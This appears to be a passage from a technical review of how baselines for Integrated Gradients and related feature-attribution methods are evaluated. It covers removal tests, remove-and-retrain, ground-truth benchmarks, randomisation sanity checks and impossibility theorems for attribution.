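Insertion looked more reliable because, on 14,000 explanations for ResNet50, the order of the methods was much steadier across replacement values, although it varied somewhat more for the vision transformer. To find the reason, Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal representation of the image with that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were strongly off-distribution, while about 80% of the deletion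 score came from images that were still close to the training data.

The tests' starting images help explain the difference. Deletion starts with the real photograph, where the score is high, so most of the area under its curve accumulates before the image has changed much. Insertion starts with an image of only replacement values. According to Picard and colleagues, it gives the best score to whichever method brings the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps, and this depends less on the replacement value. Insertion's steadier order is therefore weak evidence that it measures what the network relies on in ordinary photographs.

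*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion because it stays closer to the input. It also found that sharp maps do better on deletion because they pick out the few regions whose removal lowers the model's score most, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they also restore helpful context. A baseline that changes how concentrated the attributions are could therefore raise performance on one test and lower it on the other.

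### What happens in a linear model

Picard and colleagues show that the replacement value matters even for a linear model with weights $w_i$. Their first proposition concerns replacement with zeros. Removing feature $i$ then lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. If $u_k$ is the feature removed at step $k$, the outputs after all $d$ steps add up to

$$d\, f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d - k + 1)\, w_{u_k} x_{u_k}$$

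In a linear model, removing a feature earlier changes the output at more steps, so the sum of the outputs is smallest when the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ are removed first. Ranking features by their signed IG values with a zero baseline gives this order. So does ranking them by gradient × input, RISE or occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in output.

The second proposition concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. It states that the best deletion score goes to methods that rank features by weight, largest first, as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do in a linear model. This has the direction wrong. The noise averages 1/2, so on average it raises the output by $w_i/2$, and the sum becomes

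$$d\, f(x) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d - k + 1)\, w_{u_k}$$

A lower sum is better in the deletion test, so the features with the smallest weights should be removed first. In $f = 3a + 2b$, adding noise to $a$ raises the output by 1.5 on average, and adding it to $b$ raises it by 1. Removing $b$ first gives average outputs of 7, 8 and 9.5, while removing $a$ first gives 7, 8.5 and 9.5. The ranking claimed to be optimal in the proposition removes $a$ first, which is the worst order here. It would be optimal if the noise lay between −1 and 0. If the noise averaged zero, all orders would tie.

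The corrected result still supports the broader claim that the best ranking depends on the replacement value. When removed features are set to zero, the best ranking depends on each feature's weight and value, but when they are replaced with this kind of noise, it depends only on the weights.

In their experiments, however, Picard and colleagues replaced pixels with uniform noise instead of adding noise to them. For a linear model, removing feature $i$ this way lowers the average output by $w_i(x_i - 1/2)$. IG gives the feature the same attribution from a baseline with every feature at 1/2, which is mid-grey if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Replacing pixels with uniform noise therefore favours a mid-grey baseline, just as replacing them with zeros favours a zero baseline.

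### A replacement image for each network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value that removes the information in a pixel while keeping the image on-distribution. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell as they replaced pixels. Among existing replacement values, those that removed more information also pushed images further off-distribution, and none did both well. Many also failed to act as blank input, because the network often still predicted a class with confidence when an image consisted entirely of the replacement value.

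Picard and colleagues argue that using a generative model to fill the gap with something realistic can make a correct ranking look wrong. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct ranking puts the snow first, but when the snow is removed, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the classifier's score barely drops. They conclude that the replacement should depend on the network rather than the photograph.

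They therefore create one replacement image for each network, using a technique that designs images to produce chosen values inside it:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\rVert^2$$

Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns. The strengths of the waves, $r$, are fixed at their dataset average so that the result has some of the statistics of natural photographs. The search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the light and dark parts of each wave fall. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ gives the network's values just before its last layer. The goal of the search is to bring all these values to zero. If they all reach zero, the last layer outputs only its built-in constants, the biases.

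The images for nine networks differed greatly, which supports the view that no single image is empty for every network. The new replacement also removed information more efficiently than the older ones while staying closer to the training data.

Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. They also accept that a replacement that ignores the photograph can't completely avoid the trade-off, and that better image-specific replacements may be developed.

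A better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting rankings are more accurate. The image resembles the undecided baselines described earlier, although the biases may still favour some classes. If researchers used the image both as IG's baseline and as the replacement in a removal test, the match could bias the test towards that baseline, as it probably did in Tan's test of the maximum-entropy baseline.

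### Combining the two tests

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make the ranking of attribution methods independent of the replacement value. They tested several methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, removing groups of neighbouring pixels instead of single ones. They varied the number of groups, the replacement and the network, giving 40 set-ups. Removing the most important groups first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23.

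The ranking of IG, with its default baseline of zeros, depended on which feature groups were removed first and what replaced them. When the most important groups were removed first and replaced with pieces of random training images, IG beat both layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient. When a generative model filled the gaps instead, IG came last of the three. When the least important groups were removed first, IG came last with the training-image pieces and first with the generative model.

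Their explanation starts with a random order of removal. Suppose it gives an area of 0.8, because the replacement barely disturbs the network. A good ranking that removes the most important groups first can then lower the area by up to 0.8, so there is plenty of room to tell good rankings from bad ones. A ranking that removes the least important groups first can raise the area by only 0.2. If a random order gives 0.2 instead, the situation is reversed. The two possible gains always add up to 1, so Blücher and colleagues combine them:

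$$\text{combined score} = \text{area (least important first)} - \text{area (most important first)}$$

They call this the symmetric relevance gain. A random ranking scores zero on average, whatever values replace the removed features. Removing the least important features first is the same as running insertion backwards, so the combined score equals insertion minus deletion when both use the same replacement values. The comparison of Spectral IG with IG also uses a difference of this kind, the DiffID score.

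The combined score reduced the number of different rankings of the methods to seven, and these differed only in the positions of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across the 40 set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate tests.

Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with 10 replacement values and 12 attribution methods, and found the combined score about as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues got steadier results because they used only replacements that removed little information. Subtracting one area from the other cancels the average effect of a replacement, but it does not necessarily cancel an advantage the replacement gives to a particular method.

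Blücher and colleagues' own data show such an advantage. They computed Shapley values with four kinds of replacement and tested each ranking with all four. The table shows how far each combined score fell below the score of the matching replacement:

| Replacement in the test | Shapley values with mean colour | With random training images | With a colour from the photograph | With a fill based on nearby pixels |
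|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Random training images | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| A colour from the photograph | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| A fill based on nearby pixels | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The matching replacement won in three of the four rows and lost very narrowly in the fourth. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values with a mismatched replacement still beat every other method. In the test that filled gaps from nearby pixels, for example, the worst mismatch scored 0.40, compared with 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.23 for IG. That is a good reason to trust the test when the methods differ a lot. But in a comparison of two baselines for the same method, an advantage of 0.07 from matching could easily be larger than any real difference between them.

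### Removing features and retraining

Deletion and insertion both give the network images unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. When they replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached about 64%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed largely because they differed from its training images.

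Their test, remove and retrain, therefore trains a new network on the altered images:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10% in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average the results.
4. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
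5. Compare the accuracies with those for a random ranking. A better ranking should lower accuracy more.

IG with a black baseline did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets, whatever share of the pixels was removed. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which ranks pixels by absolute value, IG did slightly better than random. Averaging squared attributions over 15 noisy copies of each image greatly improved the results. They did not try other baselines, so the worse-than-random result applies only to signed attributions with a black baseline.

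Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the network, but, as in the particle physics experiment, the new network may rely on features that the original one ignored. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that this can be a problem when two features are highly correlated. If the original network uses only the first feature, a correct attribution ranks it first. But after that feature is removed, a retrained network can get the same information from the second, so accuracy hardly changes and the correct attribution looks poor.

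A wrong ranking can even score better on the test than the right one. Suppose a network computes $5a + c$, all the features vary equally, and the data also contain $b$, an exact copy of $a$. The network relies mainly on $a$, so $a$ should rank first. But removing $a$ and retraining does not lower accuracy, because the new network can compute $5b + c$ instead. Removing $c$ does lower accuracy if $c$ helps to predict the label and has no copy. After one removal, a ranking that wrongly puts $c$ first therefore gets the better score.

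Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature is gone. They recommend testing several levels of removal, since a sudden drop could reveal a group of redundant features. But the drop wouldn't show which copy the original network used. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, as shown by the 64% accuracy with only a tenth of the pixels.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the gaps. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object as important, and the test blanks it out. The new network can then infer the class from the position of the blank area, so accuracy stays high and the method gets a bad score. Their test fills each gap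 with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the gap's outline hard to detect. It also skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

Even this version gives higher scores to attribution maps with certain shapes. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) slightly blurred attribution maps before scoring them with both tests. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more informative about what the network does. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons using remove and retrain, and in 78 of 81 using the test of Rong and colleagues.

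Removing solid patches seems to destroy more information than removing scattered pixels, which the new network can reconstruct from their neighbours. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left accuracy at 71%, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it at 28%. Neither choice of pixels depended on the network. A map made with a single noise image as the baseline could therefore do badly on these tests because it is speckled, even if a smoother map from another baseline reflects the network no better.

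## Tests that use planted answers, labels or random weights

Removal tests tend to favour the baseline that matches the values they put in place of removed features. Other tests leave the input unchanged, so they need no replacement values. They compare the attributions with an answer known in advance or with the attributions for a random network, or check that the attributions add up to the correct total. Most of these tests still depend on the baseline in some other way.

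### A label hidden in the corner

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes an altered version of MNIST in which the brightness of each image's top left corner reveals the digit. For the digit $y$, the brightness is $255 \times y/9$, so the corner is black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images classified more than 99% of them correctly. Erasing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

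Expected gradients, with training images as references, correctly highlighted the corner, while an edge detector traced the strokes of the digit. The edge detector doesn't use the network, but its map looks better to people because they expect a network to recognise a digit by its shape. A baseline that produces convincing pictures may therefore not show what the network does.

The article does not test single baselines on these images, but the formula for IG shows that a black baseline would wrongly give the corner zero attribution for every 0, and a white baseline would do the same for every 9. Training images have corners of ten different brightnesses, so most of them differ from the input in the corner.

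This test can therefore expose a real fault in a baseline, but the fault depends on how the label was hidden. If the brightness ranged from 50 to 200, neither a black nor a white baseline would match any corner. A pass shows only that a baseline can reveal this signal.

### Answers that contain a baseline

Hiding a label in an image shows which feature matters, but not how much each feature contributes. A benchmark that gives exact contributions usually has to choose a baseline first. *XAI-Units* (2025), for example, provides models whose workings are known and calculates the correct attributions relative to a baseline. It uses zero by default because people typically consider zero neutral.

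*AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features, of which only the first five affect the class. In its linear dataset, the correct attribution for feature $j$ is

$$\frac{|w_j (x_j - \bar x_j)|}{\sum_{l} |w_l (x_l - \bar x_l)|}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight for the class and $\bar x_j$ is its average in the data. This is the absolute value of the IG attribution from the average input, rescaled so that the attributions add up to 1. Any baseline that gives different shares loses points, even if the network has learned the rule perfectly. In the earlier example of $f = 3a + 2b$ with the input (1, 2), a benchmark that used (0, 0) would declare $b$ the most important feature, and one that used (0, 1.5) would declare $a$. Such benchmarks can test whether a method works correctly for a given baseline, but not which baseline to use.

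Measuring the answers instead of calculating them still requires choosing a baseline, because each intervention has to set a connection to some value, such as zero. *FlyHack* (2026) intervened separately on each connection in vision models whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections, and compared the effects on the models' behaviour with IG's attributions. When the baseline and the intervention both used zero, the average rank correlation was 0.78 for one behaviour and 0.61 for another. About nine of IG's top 20 connections were among the 20 with the largest effects.

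*FlyHack* also paired baselines with interventions that didn't match them. The important connections still ranked high, but the sizes of the attributions were meaningful only when the intervention matched the baseline. This is some evidence that the top of a ranking can stay similar when the baseline changes, at least in these models.

### Questions about known objects

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) specify where the important pixels should be, but not exactly how much each one should contribute. The network answers questions about 10,000 computer-generated images, each showing three to ten objects on a grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the network should need only that sphere to answer it. The network answered 98.2% of such questions correctly.

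They scored the attributions in two ways:

- **Mass accuracy** is the share of the total attribution that falls on the right object. For the best results, they squared the attributions first, which gives the largest ones more weight.
- **Rank accuracy** uses only the order of the pixels. If the object covers 500 pixels, it is the share of the 500 highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object.

With a black baseline, IG scored 0.27 for both mass and rank accuracy. With the average colour of the training images as the baseline, it scored 0.71 for mass and 0.53 for rank, and the average image did nearly as well. Switching from black to the average colour moved IG from ninth to third among the 11 methods compared by mass accuracy.

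The grey surface probably explains much of the difference. Both averages are close to grey, so the background barely changes between baseline and input and gets almost no attribution. With a black baseline, every background pixel changes considerably. If the objects stood on a black surface, the black baseline would have this advantage instead. Some of the objects are also grey, so the grey baselines can give them too little attribution, and the average scores can hide this weakness.

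IG also distinguished between objects, so suppressing the background cannot explain the whole score. With the average colour as the baseline, 97% of the squared attribution fell on objects of some kind and 71% on the right one. Arras and colleagues do not report the share that fell on objects of any kind with the black baseline, so it is unclear whether the average colour is also better at picking out the right object.

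The test also assumes that the network relies on the object that the question is about. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object, and IG's scores hardly changed. For questions about shape, the network could also use the object's shadow, which counts as background. Arras and colleagues chose the best baseline using the same questions on which they reported the scores, so 0.71 is the best of three results.

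### Networks built by hand

When researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know what it computes. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 such networks, each of which detects one motif, or arrangement of atoms, in a molecule. They tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it, and found no errors. A correct explanation should rank every atom in the motif above every other atom.

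They ran IG with a baseline of zeros, and these networks give that choice an unusually clear justification. Atoms exchange messages along their bonds, and the message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is a product:

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij} W_e)$$

$x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the atoms, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond, the $W$s are weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If an atom's features are all zero, every message it sends or receives is zero. None of the 14 networks has a positive bias that could still activate the atom, so the network behaves as if the atom were absent. When all features are zero, the output is 0, which means "no motif".

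Training does not normally give a network these properties. Many networks add features instead of multiplying them, and a positive bias can produce a signal from an atom whose features are zero. A vector of zeros may therefore not represent a missing atom.

Matuszek and colleagues show one way this can go wrong with another hand-built network, which uses a more conventional type of layer. It detects molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. Its internal vector for oxygen is all zeros, the same as the baseline, so IG gives the oxygen atom no credit even though the network needs it. IG did not rank the atoms perfectly for any of 9,999 molecules. The baseline was only part of the problem, because IG also failed to credit the fluorine's neighbor, which often has a nonzero vector.

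Even with a well-justified baseline, IG can make mistakes. With the better of two ways of computing the final output, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. For one of the other three, it failed on about 15% of molecules because of how the model behaves on the line between baseline and input.

One unit in that network checks whether a nitrogen atom has four carbon neighbours. At a blend $\alpha$, each of the three factors in a message equals $\alpha$, so the unit's value is

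$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

The unit's value is 0 until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. After that, a slight increase in any of the four carbons raises it, even if that carbon is not part of the motif. Later units pass the effect on to the output. In one molecule, a carbon outside the motif ranked above two atoms in the motif, although removing it would not have changed the prediction.

Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the problem worse by building a second network for one of the motifs that IG had explained perfectly. They added layers that pass redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. Both networks make the same predictions for real molecules, but with the second, IG's ranking was perfect for only 7.6% of molecules. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks can give different outputs for blends, which no real molecule resembles.

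WOMBAT shows that IG can misrank features even when the baseline truly represents absence. Matuszek and colleagues tried only a baseline of zeros, so the test does not compare baselines. They warn against using it to declare one method better than another, because it cannot show how often these failures occur in trained networks.

### Outlines and class labels

For ordinary photographs, the closest thing to a known answer is an outline of the object, drawn by a person. Myana and colleagues used outlines to compare 12 baselines for their variant of IG. The following scores measure how well the highlighted pixels overlap with the object, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

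| Baseline | EVA-02 network | ResNet101 network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| Mean of each colour channel | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |

Noise was the worst of the three baselines with one network and the best with the other. Constant baselines such as zero and the mean were within 8.4% of one another. All the baselines had low scores, but the baselines are not necessarily the cause. Cui and Fan object to such comparisons because a mismatch could come from the attribution method, a weak network, or a network that has learned to use something people ignore.

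Haug and colleagues used class labels to compare baselines on tabular data. Their five datasets cover human movement, credit card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and the risk of reoffending, and have between 11 and 561 features. They tested IG, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP with six kinds of baseline. They replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds.

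No baseline did best throughout. On average over the datasets, four kinds were competitive: a constant, a blurred copy of the input, Gaussian noise around the input, and a sample of training data. Uniform noise and the point farthest from the input often did little better than chance. The results appear only as curves, so the exact differences are hard to read.

Uniform noise was among the best baselines for photographs in the Distill article, but it did worse on tables. Haug and colleagues suggest this is because it produces rows unlike any in the data. The similar results for the constant and blurred baselines are less surprising, because strong blurring makes the values nearly constant. Columns in a table have no natural neighbours, so for the blurred baseline Haug and colleagues shuffled the columns 1,000 times and averaged the results.

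This test still has the problems of removal even though it uses labels, because the noise is a replacement value. Using labels adds another problem, because F1 depends on whether the model is right. Suppose a spam filter wrongly flags a genuine email because of the word "free". A correct attribution ranks that word first, but replacing its count with noise may correct the mistake and raise F1, which would give the correct attribution a worse score.

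### Networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that needs neither a known answer nor a replacement value. If attributions describe what a network has learned, they should change when the network loses it. The test has three steps:

1. Compute the attributions for a trained network.
2. Replace its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output.
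3. After each replacement, compute the attributions again and compare them with the originals.

In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its attributions with those of one trained on the correct labels.

IG's result depended on whether the maps were compared by absolute or signed value. When pixels were ranked by absolute value, the rankings for the trained and randomised networks remained highly correlated, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. When pixels were ranked by signed value, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation by absolute value stayed high partly because each pixel's distance from the baseline does not depend on the network.

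Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier version of this work in *A Note about* and traced much of the high correlation to the black baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. These pixels get zero attribution in every network, so the two rankings automatically agree on them.

It is possible to calculate how large this effect is. If a share $p$ of the pixels has zero attribution in both maps and the order of the rest is unrelated, the Spearman correlation between the absolute rankings is about

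$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1 - p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.8$, this is 0.98, even though the two networks have nothing in common. With $p = 0.1$, it is only 0.27. A baseline that matches fewer pixels can therefore make IG look far more sensitive to the network's weights without making its attributions more accurate.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave a similar correlation of 0.42, because bright pixels tend to get large attributions whatever the gradients are. Keeping the signs of the attributions reduced the correlation to 0.

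The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this one. Arras and colleagues found that guided backpropagation was among the more accurate methods on their questions, while Grad-CAM, which had passed the original test, was among the worst.

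Similar maps from trained and untrained networks do not always mean that the attribution method is wrong. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with another version of MNIST, in which the brightness of noise scattered across each image encodes the label. A trained network was more than 99% accurate and an untrained one did no better than guessing, but their expected gradients maps looked the same. The trained network's map should look like scattered noise, because the noise encodes the label. The article compares the maps only by eye, and a pixel-by-pixel correlation might still show a difference.

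Passing the test is also weak evidence for a baseline, because it shows only that the attributions depend on the network's weights, not that they describe the network correctly. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass. Adebayo and colleagues recommend the test for ruling methods out, not for choosing the best one.

### Checking the sum

Cui and Fan reject both removal tests and comparisons with human judgement. They propose judging explanations by attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the model's output. This measure uses no labels, replacement values or assumptions about what the network has learned. But exact IG satisfies completeness, so its error is zero with any baseline for which its integral is well behaved, and the measure cannot be used to choose between a black image and a white one.

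The measure can still compare numbers of steps, or different starting layers inside a network. Cui and Fan used it to compare layers in DETR. For class probabilities, the average error was 0.27 when they attributed the output to features from before the encoder, more than nine times as large as for the encoder's own features. They explain that the later features' relationship with the output is closer to linear, so the sum needs fewer steps. In the image classifier VGG, the error also fell from 0.18 at the first stage to 0.08 at the fourth, but it rose to 0.13 at the fifth.

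It can also show that a method fails completeness for a stated baseline. Cui and Fan themselves write that, strictly speaking, it is inappropriate to compare methods with different baselines.

With a fixed number of steps, a baseline closer to the input usually gives a smaller error, but this is no reason to prefer it. If the baseline is the input itself, the error and all the attributions are zero.

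## What these attributions cannot tell, whatever the baseline

Even when attributions add up exactly and the baseline suits the user's question, they may give no information about how the network would respond to a small change in a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a strong version of this claim. On this sceptical view, searching for a better baseline is futile for many questions. The problem arises when a method that satisfies completeness and linearity uses a baseline far from the input.

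### Two functions with the same attribution

One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two functions:

$$g(x) = x \qquad\qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The line $g$ has slope 1 everywhere. The function $h$ rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls to 1 at the input. Its slope is 3 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, so its average slope is also 1. IG therefore gives the feature an attribution of 1 for both functions. But at the input, $g$ is increasing and $h$ is decreasing. If the feature is a loan applicant's savings, saving a little more would raise the score under $g$ and lower it under $h$.

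A baseline of 0.5 would distinguish these two functions, with attributions of 0.5 for $g$ and −0.5 for $h$. But it would not distinguish $g$ from a function that follows $g$ up to 0.5, climbs to 1.25 at 0.75 and then falls to 1. That function also gets 0.5, although it is decreasing at the input. Such a function exists for any baseline other than the input itself.

Averaging over a reference distribution does not help either, because many functions have the same output at the input and the same average output over the references. Switching to Shapley values does not help because, with a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so every method that satisfies completeness gives the same number.

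Changing the path does not solve this problem. If a function is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then every path method gives each feature the change in its own term between baseline and input. For a sum of terms like $g$ and $h$, the same problem therefore arises with Guided IG and Spectral IG as with the straight line.

When features interact, the function's behaviour far from the input can also change how IG divides the credit. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) adds a bump to a function of two features and moves it around, far from the input. IG's attributions change substantially when the bump crosses the straight line from the baseline to the input, although the function near the input stays the same. If the bump does not reach the baseline, the attributions' total stays the same, so the bump can only shift credit from one feature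 to the other.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of attributions as a test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The user computes the attributions and answers yes or no by some rule, which may involve chance. Two numbers describe how good the rule is. If $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains the models for which the true answer is yes, and $\mathcal{F}_0$ those for which it is no, then

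$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}_1} P(\text{rule answers yes}), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}_0} P(\text{rule answers no})$$

The symbol inf means the lowest value over all the models in the set, so both numbers describe the worst case. The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method and any rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

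For example, a rule that correctly identifies at least 80% of the cases where the answer is yes can't guarantee correctly identifying more than 20% of the cases where the answer is no. Answering yes at random 80% of the time, without looking at the model, does equally well.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the local behaviours in question with very different behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces and ReLU networks can both do this. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If the baseline is a reference distribution, only part of it must lie outside.

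The proof generalises the example of $g$ and $h$:

1. Take one model for which the answer is yes and another for which it is no, each a sum of one-feature terms.
2. Leave both models as they are near the input. Further away, adjust each term until the change in output from the reference to the input is the same in both models.
3. Completeness and linearity now force the two models to have identical attributions.
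4. The rule receives the same numbers for both models, so it answers yes with the same probability $p$. Its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, which add up to 1.

If only a small part of a reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood, the adjustment there has to be larger. For example, if the average output over the references needs to rise by 0.1 and only 5% of them lie outside, the output on those has to rise by 2 on average. A rich enough class still contains models with such adjustments, but as the adjustment grows, they look less like anything that training would produce.

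The theorem is about what a user can infer from the attributions of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Some other papers misreport it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that no method can satisfy both axioms, but IG does. Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

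### Average cases and trained networks

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages. For a simple family of polynomials, using the sign of the attribution to infer whether the output rises or falls near the input gives the wrong answer at least a quarter of the time. The proof tacitly assumes that the baselines have a mean of 0, so this figure may not hold for other baseline distributions.

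A small family shows how an error rate of a quarter can arise. Let

$$f(x) = ux + vx(1 - x)$$

with input 1 and baseline 0. The attribution is $u$, because the second term is 0 at both points, and the slope at the input is $u - v$. Draw $u$ and $v$ independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs when $v$ has the same sign as $u$, which happens half the time, and is also larger in size, which again happens half the time. The sign is therefore wrong in a quarter of cases. That would still beat a coin flip, so this kind of result is weaker than the worst-case theorem.

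Bilodeau and colleagues tested IG and SHAP on trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. One task was recourse, which means finding how a feature would have to change to improve the outcome. The other was detecting whether a network relied on a spurious feature. IG and SHAP performed close to chance on these tasks. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did better on tabular data, but not on images.

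These experiments are evidence that the theorem matters beyond contrived functions. They are weaker evidence that no baseline would have worked, since no experiment can test every baseline. The failure of the local methods on images suggests that a distant baseline was not the only problem there.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar gap inside networks when it compared rankings of sparse autoencoder features with the effects of intervening on those features. In the part that used a small neural network instead of a linear model, the rankings from IG, SHAP and a third method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the measured effects poorly. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore not evidence that the top features matter causally, because methods that share axioms can make the same mistakes.

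The same study changed the sentiment of texts and checked whether attributions identified the change. It scored the attributions by AUROC, the probability that a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance. Attributions scored 0.792 for inserted sentiment but only 0.520 and 0.509 for deleted sentiment, even though the model's readout registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. Many of the study's statistical associations were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

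### When attributions do carry information

The theorem does not apply to linear models. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its difference from the baseline gives the feature's weight, which can be used to predict the effect of any change to that feature.

Between linear models and arbitrary ones, what matters is how fast the slopes can change. If the slope with respect to feature $i$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ along the line from baseline to input, then

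$$\left| \frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) \right| \le \frac{L}{2}\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The fraction on the left is the average slope, and the bound limits how far it can be from the slope at the input. If $L = 1$, the baseline is at distance 1 and the average slope is 1, then the slope at the input is at least 0.5, so both slopes are positive. If the baseline is at distance 3 instead, the slope at the input could be as low as −0.5. The bound doesn't apply at the creases of a ReLU network, where slopes jump, and users rarely know $L$ for a trained network.

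Limiting the size of the slopes is not enough. No slope of $g$ or $h$ exceeds 3, yet their attributions are the same. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) similarly reports misleading SHAP scores for models whose outputs can change only at a limited rate.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out in general which assumptions make an explanation useful. They imagine a user who knows that a model belongs to some class and has seen its prediction for one input. The user then receives an explanation of that prediction. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs, on a random sample of other inputs, that the prediction alone would have allowed. They prove results for several methods on tabular data:

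| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the size of the gradient | Functions with limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Some input with a different predicted class | Continuous functions, decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

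Explaining more inputs, up to any finite number, does not make the uninformative cases informative, because a sufficiently flexible function can match every explanation in tiny regions around the explained inputs and do anything elsewhere.

Günther and colleagues' reasoning also covers IG when there are at least two features, though they do not prove a separate theorem for it. IG depends only on the gradients along one line, and a random sample of inputs almost never includes a point on that line. Changing a differentiable function only in a thin tube around the line can therefore produce the required attributions without changing the function's outputs on the sample.

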